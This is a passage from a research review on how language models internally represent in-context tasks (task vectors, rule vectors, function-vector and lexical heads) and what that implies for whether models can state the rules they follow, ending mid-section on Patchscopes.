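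A task vector can also capture only part of a task. When the demonstrations applied a different operation to each word in a list, patching in the vector at the colon restored only the first operation. Information about the later operations appeared at the commas before their answers, but patching the commas alone didn't fully restore those operations. To state such a rule, a model would have to combine information from several token positions.

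Extraction failed on two of the 14 tasks, which required counting how many of three words were colours or how many were fruits. With 32 demonstrations, the vectors recovered less than half of the accuracy that the models reached from the demonstrations themselves, at all three sizes of Gemma. Adding demonstrations kept improving the models' accuracy but not the vectors'. Function vectors also did poorly on these tasks. This matters for articulation because the m-of-K rules in *Beyond Prediction* also require counting.

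### A separate rule vector for each demonstration

In *Distributed Rule Vectors is A Key Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2024) studied rules that a model cannot infer from a single demonstration. In their main task, LLaMA-7B labels a string 0 if it has fewer than six characters and 1 otherwise. The demonstration "wkc → 0" fits many cutoffs, so the model needs several more to narrow them down. For naming capitals, a single pair such as "China → Beijing" is almost enough to identify the task. One demonstration raised the model's accuracy on capitals from 0 to 70%, but it needed more than seven to pass 80% on string length.

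Patching the state at the last arrow into a prompt without useful demonstrations transferred the capitals task. For string length, the same patch left accuracy near 50%, which is chance. The researchers then patched the states at the demonstrations' output tokens, the 0s and 1s, into a prompt with equally many demonstrations but random labels, and this recovered much of the accuracy. They call these states rule vectors and conclude that each demonstration forms its own, and that rules of this kind have no single task vector.

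Their results for several rules are less clear-cut than that:

| Rule for answering 1 | Real demonstrations | Task vector, averaged over prompts | Task vector from one prompt | Rule vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 5 characters (only a and b) | 78% | 61% | 57% | 66% |
| More than 5 characters (all letters) | 72% | 56% | 54% | 63% |
| Digit is at least 5 | 64% | 62% | 55% | 60% |
| y ≥ x, 8 demonstrations | 57% | 51% | 50% | 53% |
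| y ≥ x, 16 demonstrations | 71% | 56% | 55% | 61% |

In the first row, real demonstrations put the model 28 points above chance. The rule vectors keep 16 of those points and the averaged task vector keeps 11. For the digit rule, the averaged task vector does slightly better than the rule vectors, although Zheng and colleagues write that rule vectors won on every task. The comparison also favours rule vectors because patching them in restores many states, while patching in the averaged task vector restores only one. A fairer conclusion is that one vector loses a large part of these rules. The study covers only one model, which was already weak at several of the tasks.

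To test whether the rule vectors merely record each pair, such as "length 3, label 0", the researchers removed the directions that encode string length. This hurt accuracy in early layers but made little difference at layer 13, around where patching works best. They take this to mean that the vectors encode a more abstract version of the rule. However, this method removes only linearly encoded information, so the vectors could still encode length nonlinearly.

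More recent work describes how the contributions of separate demonstrations combine. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, computed a function vector for each prompt instead of averaging over many prompts. They then blocked the last token's attention to everything except one demonstration and the query, which gave them a smaller vector v_i for demonstration i. Finally, they tried to rebuild the full vector as a weighted sum:

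v_FV ≈ Σ_i w_i v_i

Each weight w_i belongs to a position in the prompt and stays the same across a batch of prompts. The rebuilt vectors closely matched the originals, with a mean cosine similarity of at least 0.925 (1 would mean the same direction), and the sum explained at least 87.5% of the variation. Adding the rebuilt vectors to prompts without demonstrations recovered most of the original vectors' effect.

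One vector per demonstration and one vector per task can therefore be two stages of the same process. Zheng and colleagues saw both stages for capitals, where patching worked best on the output tokens in earlier layers and on the last arrow in later layers. They didn't see the second stage for string length.

Demonstrations don't all count equally. Wang and colleagues built prompts in which two thirds of the demonstrations fitted two different rules, for example because changing certain characters and copying the word gave the same output. The function-vector heads attended more to the demonstrations that fitted only one rule. The researchers measured how evenly attention was spread with

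Ĥ = −(Σ_i p_i log p_i) / log n

where p_i is the share of attention that demonstration i receives and n is the number of demonstrations. Ĥ is 1 when the shares are equal. In ordinary prompts it stayed above 0.95. In ambiguous prompts, letting the demonstrations read one another lowered it by 0.08 to 0.15 on average, as attention moved further towards the informative ones.

These were mostly tasks like capitals and past tenses, where one clear demonstration points to the whole rule. Placing a cutoff between five and six characters requires comparing two demonstrations, "abcde" labeled 0 and "abcdef" labeled 1. A weighted sum could easily keep the tendency for long strings to get 1 but blur the cutoff. A model using such a sum would label most strings correctly without having an exact cutoff to report. This would produce an articulation gap even if the model stated everything its vector contained.

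### What a blended demonstration leaves out

Dong and colleagues, whose theory treats a task vector as a blend of the demonstrations, used it to predict which tasks a single vector can't handle. In their simplified transformer, a model with one demonstration, input x̄ and output ȳ, answers a query q with

ŷ = ȳ (x̄ · q)

The part in brackets is a single number, so every prediction points along ȳ or directly away from it. Such a mapping has rank one.

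Take the task of switching a letter's case, where "a" becomes "A" and "A" becomes "a". Let the vector for "a" be (1, 0) and the vector for "A" be (0, 1). If the model keeps the two demonstrations separate and adds their predictions, the query "a" gives

(0, 1) × 1 + (1, 0) × 0 = (0, 1)

which is "A", as it should be. If it first blends the demonstrations equally, then x̄ and ȳ are both (½, ½), and the same query gives

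(½, ½) × ½ = (¼, ¼)

This blend is equally close to "a" and "A", and the query "A" produces the same blend. It still contains the letter but no longer contains which case maps to which.

Dong and colleagues tested this on Llama-7B with ten demonstrations, using tasks that run in one direction and versions that mix both directions. In each cell, the first figure is for ordinary demonstrations and the second for the task vector:

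| Task | One direction | Both directions mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Lower case to upper case | 100% / 91% | 100% / 55% |
| English to French | 83% / 84% | 54% / 35% |
| Present tense to "-ing" form | 99% / 95% | 80% / 41% |
| Singular to plural | 88% / 78% | 76% / 51% |

On the letter task, the model with the vector gave the right letter but was near chance on its case, as the toy example predicts. The French result is harder to interpret because the model did badly with the demonstrations too.

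The theory allows two exceptions, because a rank-one mapping can swap x and y if they are equal or exact opposites (y = −x). Copying a letter is the first case, and the vector reached 98% on it. Dong and colleagues treat antonyms as the second, and there the vector scored 73% against 83% for demonstrations. Taken literally, though, the theory also implies that a single vector couldn't capitalize 26 different letters, since every prediction would lie along one line. In practice the vector scores 91% on that task, so the later layers of a trained model must supply most of the mapping. The theory is more useful as a guide to what gets lost, which is the pairing between kinds of input and kinds of output.

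Giving the model more vectors helps only a little. With four demonstrations in Llama-13B, replacing the state at every arrow instead of only the last raised accuracy on the mixed tasks from 70.4% to 72.5%.

Many artificial labelling rules need only one direction, so this limit doesn't by itself explain why models misstate them. For example, the AND rule in *Beyond Prediction* requires x1, x2 and x4 each to be low or medium. A model can give an item one point for each condition it meets and answer HELPS if the total is three. For an OR rule the total must be at least one, and for an m-of-K rule at least m. A set of weights and a cutoff can therefore represent any rule of these three kinds exactly. The difficulty is getting the right weights and cutoff, and an average over the demonstrations may supply only rough ones.

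### Familiar tasks and unnatural variants

A model may also treat a rule differently depending on whether it met something similar in training. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, first studied this in small transformers that they trained themselves. In one experiment, each sequence consists of rolls of one biased die, and the model has to infer which die it is. For dice that were common in training, the model's state at position t was approximately

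h_t ≈ μ_t + Σ_k β_{t,k} θ_k + ν_{s_t}

where μ_t is the average state at that position, θ_k is the task vector for die k, and ν_{s_t} represents the latest roll. The weights β_{t,k} are never negative and add up to one. With three dice, each starts at about a third. As the rolls accumulate, the weights closely follow the probabilities that Bayes' rule would assign to each die.

Models with varied enough training could also predict sequences from sources they had never seen, but they used different directions for these. The clearest test used sequences in which each token's probabilities depend on the token before it. Suppressing the directions used for familiar sources removed all of the models' gain from context on those sources, but only 13% of the gain on new ones. Suppressing a second set of directions, at right angles to the first, removed 99.6% of the gain on new sources and 2% of the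 gain on familiar ones. This second set encodes running statistics of the context, such as how often one token follows another.

Yan and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in 12 pretrained language models, using 12 of the word tasks from Todd and colleagues. They paired each task with an unnatural variant. Some variants altered the input word, as in "cat → caT" or "run → runrun". Others took the normal answer and spelled it backwards or with digits in place of letters. For each state h, the researchers measured how much the familiar task vectors could account for:

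R² = 1 − ‖h − ĥ‖² / ‖h − h̄‖²

Here ĥ is the combination of the task vectors closest to h, and h̄ is the mean state. In 11 of the models, R² was between 0.51 and 0.67 for familiar tasks and between −0.05 and 0.12 for the variants. The exception was Gemma-3-4B, where R² was 0.70 for familiar tasks and 0.41 for the variants. But R² was 0.38 there even for ordinary prose, so the model's states seem to share a large component unrelated to the task.

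For familiar tasks, the states converged quickly. After four demonstrations, the largest weight corresponded to the right task out of five at least 97% of the time in every model. But models could perform some of the variants without their states moving onto the familiar directions. For example, Qwen2.5-7B scored 60% on antonyms and 53% on capitalizing the last letter.

Despite these results, unnatural tasks could have reusable vectors of their own that point in new directions. Yan and colleagues count giving a word's first letter as unnatural, but Nadaf steered instruction-tuned Llama to do it with 78% accuracy on average, after predicting before any experiments that character-level tasks would fail. Nadaf's prompts named the task, though, which makes it easier. Any task left out when computing the directions might also score low, so it would help to leave out a familiar task and measure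 how much of it the directions explain. Yan and colleagues also intervened on the small transformers but only observed the pretrained ones.

Still, the difference could matter a lot for how well a model can state its rule. Familiar tasks have names, and training may have linked a direction such as English-to-French to words like "translate". For a strange rule, the model may have only statistics of the examples, with no name linked to them. If it then describes the familiar task whose direction is nearest, the statement will look like a plausible guess, even though it came from an internal vector. So a model that wrongly states a familiar rule for strange demonstrations may still have drawn on its own representation of the task.

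### Adding one, in several pieces

In off-by-one addition, the demonstrations are sums such as 1 + 1 = 3 and 2 + 2 = 5, and the model should complete 3 + 3 = with 7. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* traces how Gemma 2 9B does this. The model computes the ordinary sum in its earlier layers. At each demonstrated answer, one group of attention heads appears to detect that the number differs from the expected one. At the final equals sign, a second group retrieves this information and writes "+1" into the residual stream.

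The second group contains six main heads. The researchers replaced the outputs of these heads with the outputs the same heads produced on ordinary sums. Accuracy on off-by-one addition fell from 86% to zero, and the model went back to ordinary addition with 100% accuracy. Replacing the outputs of six random heads had little effect.

None of these heads produces the whole function alone. The researchers added the output of each head, including three weaker ones, to a prompt where the model would otherwise copy a digit x, and recorded how the likelihood of each digit changed. One head raises the likelihood of x + 1, another lowers that of x − 1, a third raises that of every digit above x, and a fourth lowers that of x. For x = 3, the four effects together raise the likelihood of 4 the most, but only the first head raises 4 specifically. Someone who decoded only the third head might describe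 the rule as "give a larger number".

These heads also differ from the function-vector heads in earlier experiments. In Llama 2 7B they are in layers 29 to 31 of 32, whereas Todd and colleagues found function-vector heads before layer 20. The researchers suggest that the late heads do a similar job but are used only when a task has a second step. Because the model assembles the "+1" this late, very few layers remain in which a statement of the rule could use it. But the rule is easy to infer from the written sums, so a model could state it correctly without using these heads. Disabling the six heads and asking for the rule would help test the separate-inference account, which allows the model to stop adding one and still say that every answer is one too high.

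The mechanism works poorly for rules with conditions, and classification rules consist almost entirely of conditions. Base-8 addition, which has no digits 8 or 9, shows the problem. In base 8, 60 + 16 is 76, as in ordinary addition, but 25 + 16 is 43 instead of 41, and 13 + 35 is 50 instead of 48. The model therefore has to adjust the ordinary answer only in some cases. With 32 demonstrations, Gemma wrongly adjusted 7% of the sums that needed no change. It made no adjustment to 83% of sums like 25 + 16, and it made the full adjustment to only 16% of sums like 13 + 35. It had learned something like "sometimes add 2" but not when to do it.

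### Testing a condition and choosing a label

*Test, then Route* (Thavarasa and Sukumar, 2026) is the study whose rules most resemble the artificial ones in articulation research. Its main rule is to output "dog" if a number is greater than 5 and "cat" otherwise. To follow it, a model has to test the condition and then choose the matching label, which the researchers call routing. They asked whether a model tests and routes in separate steps.

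In an ordinary prompt, the two are hard to tell apart, because "dog" always goes with a true condition. The researchers separated them by also using a rule with the labels swapped, so that numbers above 5 give "cat". They ran the model on a base prompt with the normal rule and a number such as 8, for which the answer is "dog". They then patched in the state at the last token from one of three other prompts, called donors:

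| Donor prompt | Condition | Donor's own answer | Base prompt's new answer if the state carries the condition | New answer if the state carries the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal rule, number 3 | False | cat | cat | cat |
| Swapped rule, number 8 | True | cat | dog | cat |
| Swapped rule, number 3 | False | dog | cat | dog |

The last two rows are the informative ones. If the patched state carries only "true" or "false", the remaining layers apply the base prompt's labels to it. If the state already carries the label word, they just output it.

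Gemma-3-4B carried the condition and the label at different depths. At layers 20 to 22, the state from the third row changed the answer 97 to 100% of the time and the state from the second row never did, so these layers carry the condition. At layer 23, the second row's state changed the answer 99% of the time and the third row's never did, so the state there carried the label. The researchers repeated this with three models and six languages, and 17 of the 18 combinations met the criterion they had set in advance for an isolated test of the condition. The exception, Qwen3-8B in Tamil, narrowly missed it at the layer selected by their rule but met it at another. They found the same band of layers for other conditions, such as whether a word starts with a vowel.

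Testing is modular in the sense that researchers can change the result of the test at one stage without disturbing how the model turns it into a label. However, the middle layers might carry the number itself instead of the result of the test. Patching a state from the number 4 under a "greater than 3" rule into a prompt with a "greater than 5" rule would distinguish these possibilities, but Thavarasa and Sukumar acknowledge that they didn't run this patch. They did find that the original digit's influence had faded by layer 20.

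Routing gave a different result. The researchers trained a method to find a few directions in the later layers that, when swapped between prompts, would change "dog" to "cat" and the reverse. The swap worked on every new test item in all three models. A general router, such as "give the first label if true and the second if false", should also switch "fox" and "owl", but these directions did so at most 1.3% of the time. In Gemma-3-4B, they still switched "dog" and "cat" at least 97% of the time when the rest of the prompt was in Tamil or Chinese. So the directions are specific to those two words, not to their roles in the rule. Training on two pairs of labels at once didn't produce directions that worked for "fox" and "owl" either.

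A general router could still exist in a form these methods would miss, such as attention that looks up the right label in the prompt. But other results also point to representations that depend on particular labels. *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* (2025) trains task vectors directly instead of copying them from a run, and finds that they transfer between tasks only to the extent that the tasks' label sets overlap. Wang found that the same heads can work against the correct label under one rule and support correct predictions in another task.

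The most important limitation for articulation is that the middle layers represent the result of applying the rule to one number. "True" doesn't include "greater than 5", so a model couldn't state the rule from this state, however well it put the state into words. The condition has to come from somewhere else. In this experiment, every prompt contained the written rule as well as eight demonstrations, so the model would only have had to copy the rule to state it. The same donors would be more informative in prompts where the model has to work out the rule from demonstrations alone.

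Fine-tuned GPT-3 sometimes labelled inputs correctly under the rule "does not contain the word" and then wrote that they do contain it. If models represent the condition and the labels separately, this error could occur when the statement draws on the condition but not on how its result maps to True and False. This is only a possibility, since nobody used donor prompts on that model, and a tendency to repeat words from the inputs would produce the same mistake.

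### Different rules in the two kinds of experiment

Most studies of task vectors use familiar word tasks, while most studies of articulation use artificial classification rules, so their results are hard to combine. When a model misstates an m-of-K rule, it may have no single vector for the rule, so the failure isn't good evidence against the shared-vector account. A vector that reproduces antonyms almost perfectly also doesn't show that a similar vector produces the labels HELPS and HURTS.

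The lack of a single vector can't fully explain the articulation gap, though. Models label many of these items correctly, so they extract useful information from the demonstrations in some form. After training, a small model could state nearly all m-of-K rules, whether or not one vector contained the rule.

A useful experiment would measure how well models apply and state the same rules, from familiar ones such as plurals to strange ones such as "cat → caT". If both abilities use the same vector, models should state a rule better when its vector preserves more of their accuracy in applying it. But a positive result would be ambiguous, because familiar rules also have common names and are easier to guess.

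Switching the case of letters avoids much of this problem. The rule takes only a few words to state, and Llama-7B follows it perfectly after ten demonstrations, but with a single task vector the model is near chance at choosing the case. Suppose a model that shows this pattern states the rule correctly, and still does so when the experimenter replaces the letters with other paired symbols to make the rule harder to guess. The statement then probably doesn't come from the vector at the last arrow. It could still come from several vectors together, so the experimenter would also have to patch the states at the other arrows and at the demonstrated outputs.

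## Demonstrations and written instructions compared inside the model

A model can do the antonym task from a written instruction, without seeing any example pairs. Given "Write the opposite of this word: happy", it should answer "sad". If demonstrations and instructions produce the same internal representation of the task, that representation is already linked to words such as "opposite", because reading those words can produce it. This link would make it easier to explain how a model gets from the representation to a stated rule. If demonstrations and instructions produce separate representations, the one from demonstrations may have no such link.

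### Extracting a function vector from an instruction

In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) adapted the function-vector method to written instructions. They had Llama-3.1-405B work out each task from demonstrations and write instructions, such as "Create an opposing term" for antonyms, for a smaller model to follow. For each task, they kept the five instructions that worked best and averaged each attention head's output over 100 prompts that the smaller model answered correctly.

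To rank the heads by causal indirect effect, Davidson and colleagues also needed prompts that don't reveal the task. Todd and colleagues had shuffled the outputs of the demonstrations, but an instruction has no outputs to shuffle. Davidson and colleagues instead replaced the instruction with three kinds of text of similar length and probability: a string of unrelated tokens, an extract from Wikipedia, and an instruction for another task. For "Create an opposing term", the extract was "In normal gas exchange" and the other instruction was "Change to past state".

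The third replacement still tells the model that it has a task, so it should help isolate heads that respond to antonyms in particular. The other two may also pick out heads that respond to being given any task. The top heads differed little between the three replacements, and the researchers averaged over all three, and over short and long instructions.

The researchers tested 12 models on about 50 tasks, using the top 20 attention heads for each kind of prompt. In the best models, adding the instruction vector raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50% on prompts with neither instructions nor demonstrations. With the instructions themselves, accuracy was 71 to 85% in the four Llama models the study concentrates on. The vector worked badly in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, partly because the researchers inserted it a third of the way through the layers of every model, too early for this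 one.

### How many heads the two kinds of prompt share

The top 20 heads for demonstrations and the top 20 for instructions had only seven heads in common in the two Llama-3.2-3B models (base and instruction-tuned), and only four in the two Llama-3.1-8B models. Davidson and colleagues conclude that the models process the two kinds of prompt through different but partly overlapping mechanisms.

The overlap is small, but at least ten times larger than expected by chance. In the 3B models, which have 672 heads, two random sets of 20 would share on average 20 × 20 / 672 ≈ 0.6 heads. In the 8B models, which have 1,024 heads, they would share about 0.4.

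The cutoff at 20 also suits demonstrations better than instructions. In these four models, the top demonstration heads had on average 2.2 to 4.8 times the causal effect of the top instruction heads, which suggests that an instruction's effect is spread over more heads. A list of 20 therefore leaves out more of that effect, and demonstrations could also use some of the missing heads.

The shared heads tended to be in later layers, where their outputs for the two kinds of prompt were also more alike. This would fit a model that processes demonstrations and instructions differently at first, with the results becoming more similar before it answers.

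### Heads from one prompt, activations from the other

A function vector depends on which heads the researchers sum and on which prompts they average the heads' outputs over. Davidson and colleagues varied these separately to make two mixed vectors:

Σ_{a ∈ 𝒜_I} ā^D  and  Σ_{a ∈ 𝒜_D} ā^I

𝒜_D and 𝒜_I are the top heads for demonstrations and instructions, and ā^D and ā^I are a head's average outputs on demonstration and instruction prompts. The first vector uses the instruction heads with their average outputs on demonstrations, and the second uses the demonstration heads with their average outputs on instructions.

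Both mixed vectors worked less well than the ordinary ones. The first usually worked better than the second, except in base models given prompts with shuffled demonstrations. Vectors built from unrelated heads gave no improvement, so the choice of heads matters. Davidson and colleagues infer that instruction heads play a minor part in learning from demonstrations, while demonstration heads are less useful for following instructions.

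They support this with the heads' causal effects. The table gives the average rise in the probability of the right answer, in percentage points:

| Model | Demonstration prompts: demonstration heads | Demonstration prompts: instruction heads | Instruction prompts: instruction heads | Instruction prompts: demonstration heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.39 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 2.56 | 0.41 | 0.72 | 0.27 |
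| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.36 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.47 | 0.37 | 0.67 | 0.19 |

In all four models, instruction heads have a larger effect on demonstration prompts than demonstration heads have on instruction prompts. But the important heads generally have larger effects on demonstration prompts. Instruction heads have only 16 to 25% of the effect of demonstration heads on demonstration prompts, while demonstration heads have 28 to 50% of the effect of instruction heads on instruction prompts. By this relative measure, demonstration heads have the larger effect on the other prompt type in every model.

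Davidson and colleagues reply to such objections that the median head has a larger effect on instruction prompts. However, the median effect is at most about 0.001 percentage points, so it is weak evidence about the heads that matter. The mixed vectors' accuracy is also hard to interpret, because the better mixture is the one with activations from demonstrations, which may simply be stronger. The asymmetry is therefore weaker evidence for two mechanisms than the small overlap between the lists is.

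### Adding both vectors, and what post-training changes

If the two vectors carry different information, adding both should work better than adding one. It did in three of the four main models, all except base Llama-3.1-8B. But adding two vectors also changes the residual stream more, so Davidson and colleagues tried adding the same vector twice. In some cases this worked about as well as adding both, so part of the benefit comes from the larger change alone. Adding the same vector twice compared less well with adding both when they inserted the vectors at the best layer instead of a third of the way through the model.

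The instruction vectors were much more effective in models that had been through post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant. OLMo 2 is a family of models released at several stages of training. Its instruction vectors became more effective after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example responses, and again after training on preferences between responses. A final stage of reinforcement learning made little difference.

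With the five best instructions for each task, the base OLMo model already scored 82%, compared with 84% for the final one, so a better ability to follow instructions can't be the whole explanation. The base model must have been getting the task from the instruction in some way that a sum of 20 heads doesn't capture well. Vectors from the final model also worked nearly as well in the base model as in the final one, so the base model could already respond to such a vector, even though giving it instructions didn't produce a good one.

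However, post-training didn't make the models process the two kinds of prompt more similarly. The number of shared heads stayed the same in the Llama models, and the outputs of those heads became no more alike. Post-training seems to have strengthened a separate mechanism for turning instructions into tasks. It might also strengthen the mechanism for turning tasks into descriptions, but these experiments don't test that.

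### One vector for text, images and instructions

*Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations* (Luo, Darrell and Bar, 2024) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion for models that accept images as well as text. The researchers copied the whole residual-stream state, as Hendel and colleagues did, instead of summing selected heads. One of their six tasks was to give an animal's Latin name. They took the state after five text examples, such as "Gray Wolf : Canis lupus", and patched it into a prompt that contained only a picture of another animal.

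The table shows the average accuracy on pictures over the six tasks. Always giving the most common answer from the examples would score 14%.

| Model | Text examples in the prompt | Vector from text examples | Image examples in the prompt | Vector from image examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | 18% | 32% | – | – |
| Mantis-Fuyu | 9% | 31% | 18% | 20% |
| Idefics2 | 18% | 51% | 43% | 31% |

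A vector from text therefore works on pictures, and on average works better than one from pictures. The scores in the first column are low because the model mostly described the picture, even though it could have built the same vector from the text examples in the prompt and retrieved it when it reached the picture. A model can thus have a usable vector earlier in its context and fail to use it later. The same could happen when someone asks for the rule after the demonstrations.

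The researchers tested instructions in Idefics2 only. A vector from a single instruction, such as "The capital city of the country:", worked about as well as a vector from five examples. Averaging the two vectors improved on the example vector by 18%. Instruction vectors could also override a task already in the prompt. When the prompt asked for one kind of creative text, such as a book title, and the vector came from a request for another kind, the model attempted the new task 65% of the time. It did so only 6% of the time when the new request was instead put in the system prompt (general instructions that come before the user's).

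Luo and colleagues treat the benefit of combining vectors as a sign that instructions and examples complement each other within a shared representation, while Davidson and colleagues treat a similar benefit as evidence that the vectors carry different information. Averaging the two vectors avoids doubling the strength of the intervention, but it can also cancel noise from the particular examples, so it could help even if both vectors carried the same information about the task.

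In a plot of Idefics2's states, vectors from text and image examples mostly grouped by task, though those for naming a food's colour and naming its flavour overlapped. The plot doesn't include instruction vectors, so the evidence for those is only that they have the right effect, and two quite different vectors could have the same effect.

### Concept vectors across formats

Opiełka and colleagues looked for shared representations in a third way. Their concept vectors come from heads whose outputs stay similar when the same relation appears in another format. To find these heads, they measured the cosine similarity between each head's outputs on every pair of 1,050 prompts, then checked how well these similarities matched a table with a 1 for pairs that show the same relation and a 0 for all others. A head scores well if its output on an English antonym prompt is closer to its output on a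 multiple-choice antonym prompt than to its output on an English synonym prompt.

The top five heads in this ranking include none of the top five function-vector heads, and the top 20 in each list have at most four heads in common in any of the four models. The lists overlap more further down. In Llama 3.1 8B, 28 of the top 100 heads were the same, compared with about ten expected by chance.

Opiełka and colleagues had patched only within one format, which could have made them miss the concept-vector heads. To check, they took each head's average output from one format in Llama 3.1 70B and put it into spoiled prompts in another. In each of the six combinations, the five most effective heads included between one and four of the usual function-vector heads but none of the top five concept-vector heads. The most stable representation of the relation therefore doesn't seem to be the main driver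 of the completions.

The earlier paper *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2025) found that concept vectors could represent the right relation even when the model answered incorrectly. If a model stated the rule from such a vector, it could correctly say "opposites" after failing to give a word's opposite.

The earlier study also found relations with no stable vector. For "next" and "previous", it compared familiar sequences, as in "Monday → Tuesday", with strings of symbols where the answer is the letter before or after an asterisk. The representations grouped by the type of list or by whether the items were words or letters, rather than by the relation. If stated rules depend on concept vectors, models should be worse at recognising and stating "next" than "antonym" across such formats.

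The prompts were all demonstrations, whether in English, in another language, or in multiple-choice form. The results therefore show only that some heads are insensitive to the format of demonstrations, not that the same heads respond to a written instruction such as "Write the opposite".

### Heads whose outputs name the task

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, compared demonstrations with instructions and found much more in common than Davidson and colleagues had. They applied the logit lens to individual heads instead of whole vectors and looked for heads that produce words describing the task, which they call lexical task heads. For antonyms, one such head in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave "opposite" and "reverse" for both kinds of prompt.

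A head counts as lexical for a task if at least one of its top ten tokens is on a list of task words for at least 10% of the prompts of one kind, either demonstrations or instructions. Across 17 tasks, demonstrations and instructions shared an average of 73% of a task's lexical heads. These heads were mostly different from the function-vector heads.

The criterion is lenient, and some of the words on the lists are common, such as "after" for the next item in a sequence. Using the same list for both kinds of prompt also guarantees that the heads produce related words for both. An instruction such as "The capital city of Japan is" already contains the task words, so a head could be copying them. Copying can't explain the results for demonstrations, though, because "city" doesn't appear in "England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:".

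Patching provides stronger evidence. Yang and colleagues averaged the heads' outputs over prompts of one kind, amplified them, and inserted them into a prompt with no task information, such as "Japan:". Outputs from demonstrations and from instructions had similar effects, recovering between 10% and 90% of performance depending on the task. Outputs from a related task, such as naming a country's currency, did not have this effect. The heads can therefore influence completions, but the amplification makes it harder to tell how much influence they have in an ordinary run.

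These heads also respond to the rule the demonstrations suggest. In one test, the model had to pick the even number from each pair. With [2, 5] → 2 and [3, 4] → 4 as demonstrations, it was right 94% of the time. When the second demonstration was [4, 3] → 4, the rule could also be "pick the first number", and accuracy fell to zero. The ambiguous prompts activated fewer of the heads for "even" and more of the heads for "first". If a model draws on these heads when it states a rule, the same change in demonstrations should make it say "the first number".

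But the words for the even-number rule were "pair", "two" and "duo", which are related to evenness but don't state the rule, although "pair" does mean "even" in French. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they studied tasks with simple descriptions and that the mechanism may not extend to more abstract ones. A rule such as "at least three of these four attributes are low" has no single word for a head to produce.

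A test with computer code shows how performing a task and naming it might be connected. The researchers amplified the heads for "Python" while the model was writing JavaScript. Amplifying them moderately made the model switch to Python 90% of the time, while amplifying them more strongly made it just repeat the word "Python". Of these experiments, this one comes closest to supporting the shared-vector account, but it involves lexical heads, not function vectors, and repeating a word is very different from answering a question about the rule.

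### Why the methods disagree

The studies select different things inside the model and compare them in different ways:

| Study | What it selects | Main comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson and colleagues | Heads that make the right answer more likely | Lists of top heads for demonstrations and instructions | 4 or 7 of 20 shared |
| Luo and colleagues | The whole state before the answer | Whether a vector from one kind of prompt works in another | It often does |
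| Opiełka and colleagues | Heads with similar outputs for the same relation | Similarity across formats of demonstrations | More stable than function vectors |
| Yang and colleagues | Heads whose outputs decode to task words | Lists of heads, and patching | 73% of heads shared |

Different heads can produce the same representation, because they write into the same residual stream. One group could write "antonym" there after the model reads demonstrations, and another group could write the same thing after it reads an instruction. Davidson and colleagues would count these as different heads, while Luo and colleagues would see one state, because their method copies everything accumulated in the stream.

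Different selection methods can also produce different lists of heads for the same task and demonstrations. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) compares Todd and colleagues' ranking with a second method in Gemma-2-2B. The two methods chose mostly different heads, from different layers, and neither consistently worked better. For antonyms, the best result (82%) came from choosing heads by one method and building the vector by the other. But in GPT-J, the second method chose four to seven of Todd and colleagues' ten heads. Davidson and colleagues used one ranking for both kinds of prompt, so a change of method can't explain the small overlap they found. Still, the Gemma result shows that different groups of heads can carry usable information about the same task.

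Cosine similarity can mislead as well. Suppose the first two numbers in a vector record the prompt's format and the third records the task. An antonym vector from an open-ended prompt might be (10, 0, 1), and one from a multiple-choice prompt (0, 10, 1). Their cosine similarity is

1 / (√101 × √101) ≈ 0.01

so they look unrelated, although they carry exactly the same information about the task. If later layers respond mainly to the third number, either vector will work.

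Something like this may happen in Llama 3.1 70B, where function vectors for the same relation are nearly orthogonal between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts. Yet in the cross-format test by Opiełka and colleagues, one head's average output from multiple-choice prompts raised the probability of the right answer in spoiled open-ended English prompts by 23 percentage points. In the other direction, the largest rise was 2 points. A small shared part can have a large effect while barely changing the cosine similarity, although Opiełka and colleagues argue that a shared representation of the relation should show up there.

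High similarity can be just as misleading, because whole states share a lot that is unrelated to the task. When Luo and colleagues compared vectors from a vision-language model with those from the text-only model it was built on, mismatched pairs still had an average similarity of 0.58.

The results are therefore compatible. A model could read demonstrations and instructions with mostly different heads and produce mostly different vectors, while the vectors still share a smaller part that identifies the task. Researchers could test this by removing from each vector the part common to all tasks in its format, comparing what remains, and checking whether the remainder still works in the other format.

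### Reading an instruction and writing one

Following an instruction requires a model to turn words into a task, while stating a rule requires the reverse. A model might respond correctly to "Write the opposite" without being able to produce that description from four example pairs, just as people often understand a foreign word they couldn't have come up with themselves.

Separate heads for reading instructions are only indirect evidence against the shared-vector account, because the model could put its demonstration vector into words through components it doesn't use to read instructions. Shared heads would also be indirect evidence for the account, since the model could still infer the rule again from the pairs when asked for it, without using those heads.

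Davidson and colleagues had Llama-3.1-405B state rules by writing instructions from demonstrations, but they didn't examine its internal states as it did so. Its instructions were sometimes inconsistent. For one task that involved picking the odd word out of five, it variously described the target as a verb or action, an adverb or adjective, and a word that isn't a concrete object. Comparing the model's internal states as it wrote these descriptions could show whether the differences began in its representation of the task or only in the wording.

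Researchers could run a variant of the swap experiment described earlier on the lexical heads. They would replace those heads' outputs at the arrows of the antonym prompt with the same heads' outputs from synonym prompts, and leave the function-vector heads unchanged. If the model still answered "sad" but stated that the words have similar meanings, its statement would depend on an internal representation of the task other than the function vector.

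## Getting a model to describe a vector placed in its prompt

The logit lens returns single tokens, but stating a rule usually takes a phrase. In *Patchscopes*, Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024) get phrases by taking a vector from one prompt, inserting it into a second prompt designed to elicit a description, and letting the model continue the text.

### Patchscopes step by step

An experimenter could apply the method to the antonym task in four steps:

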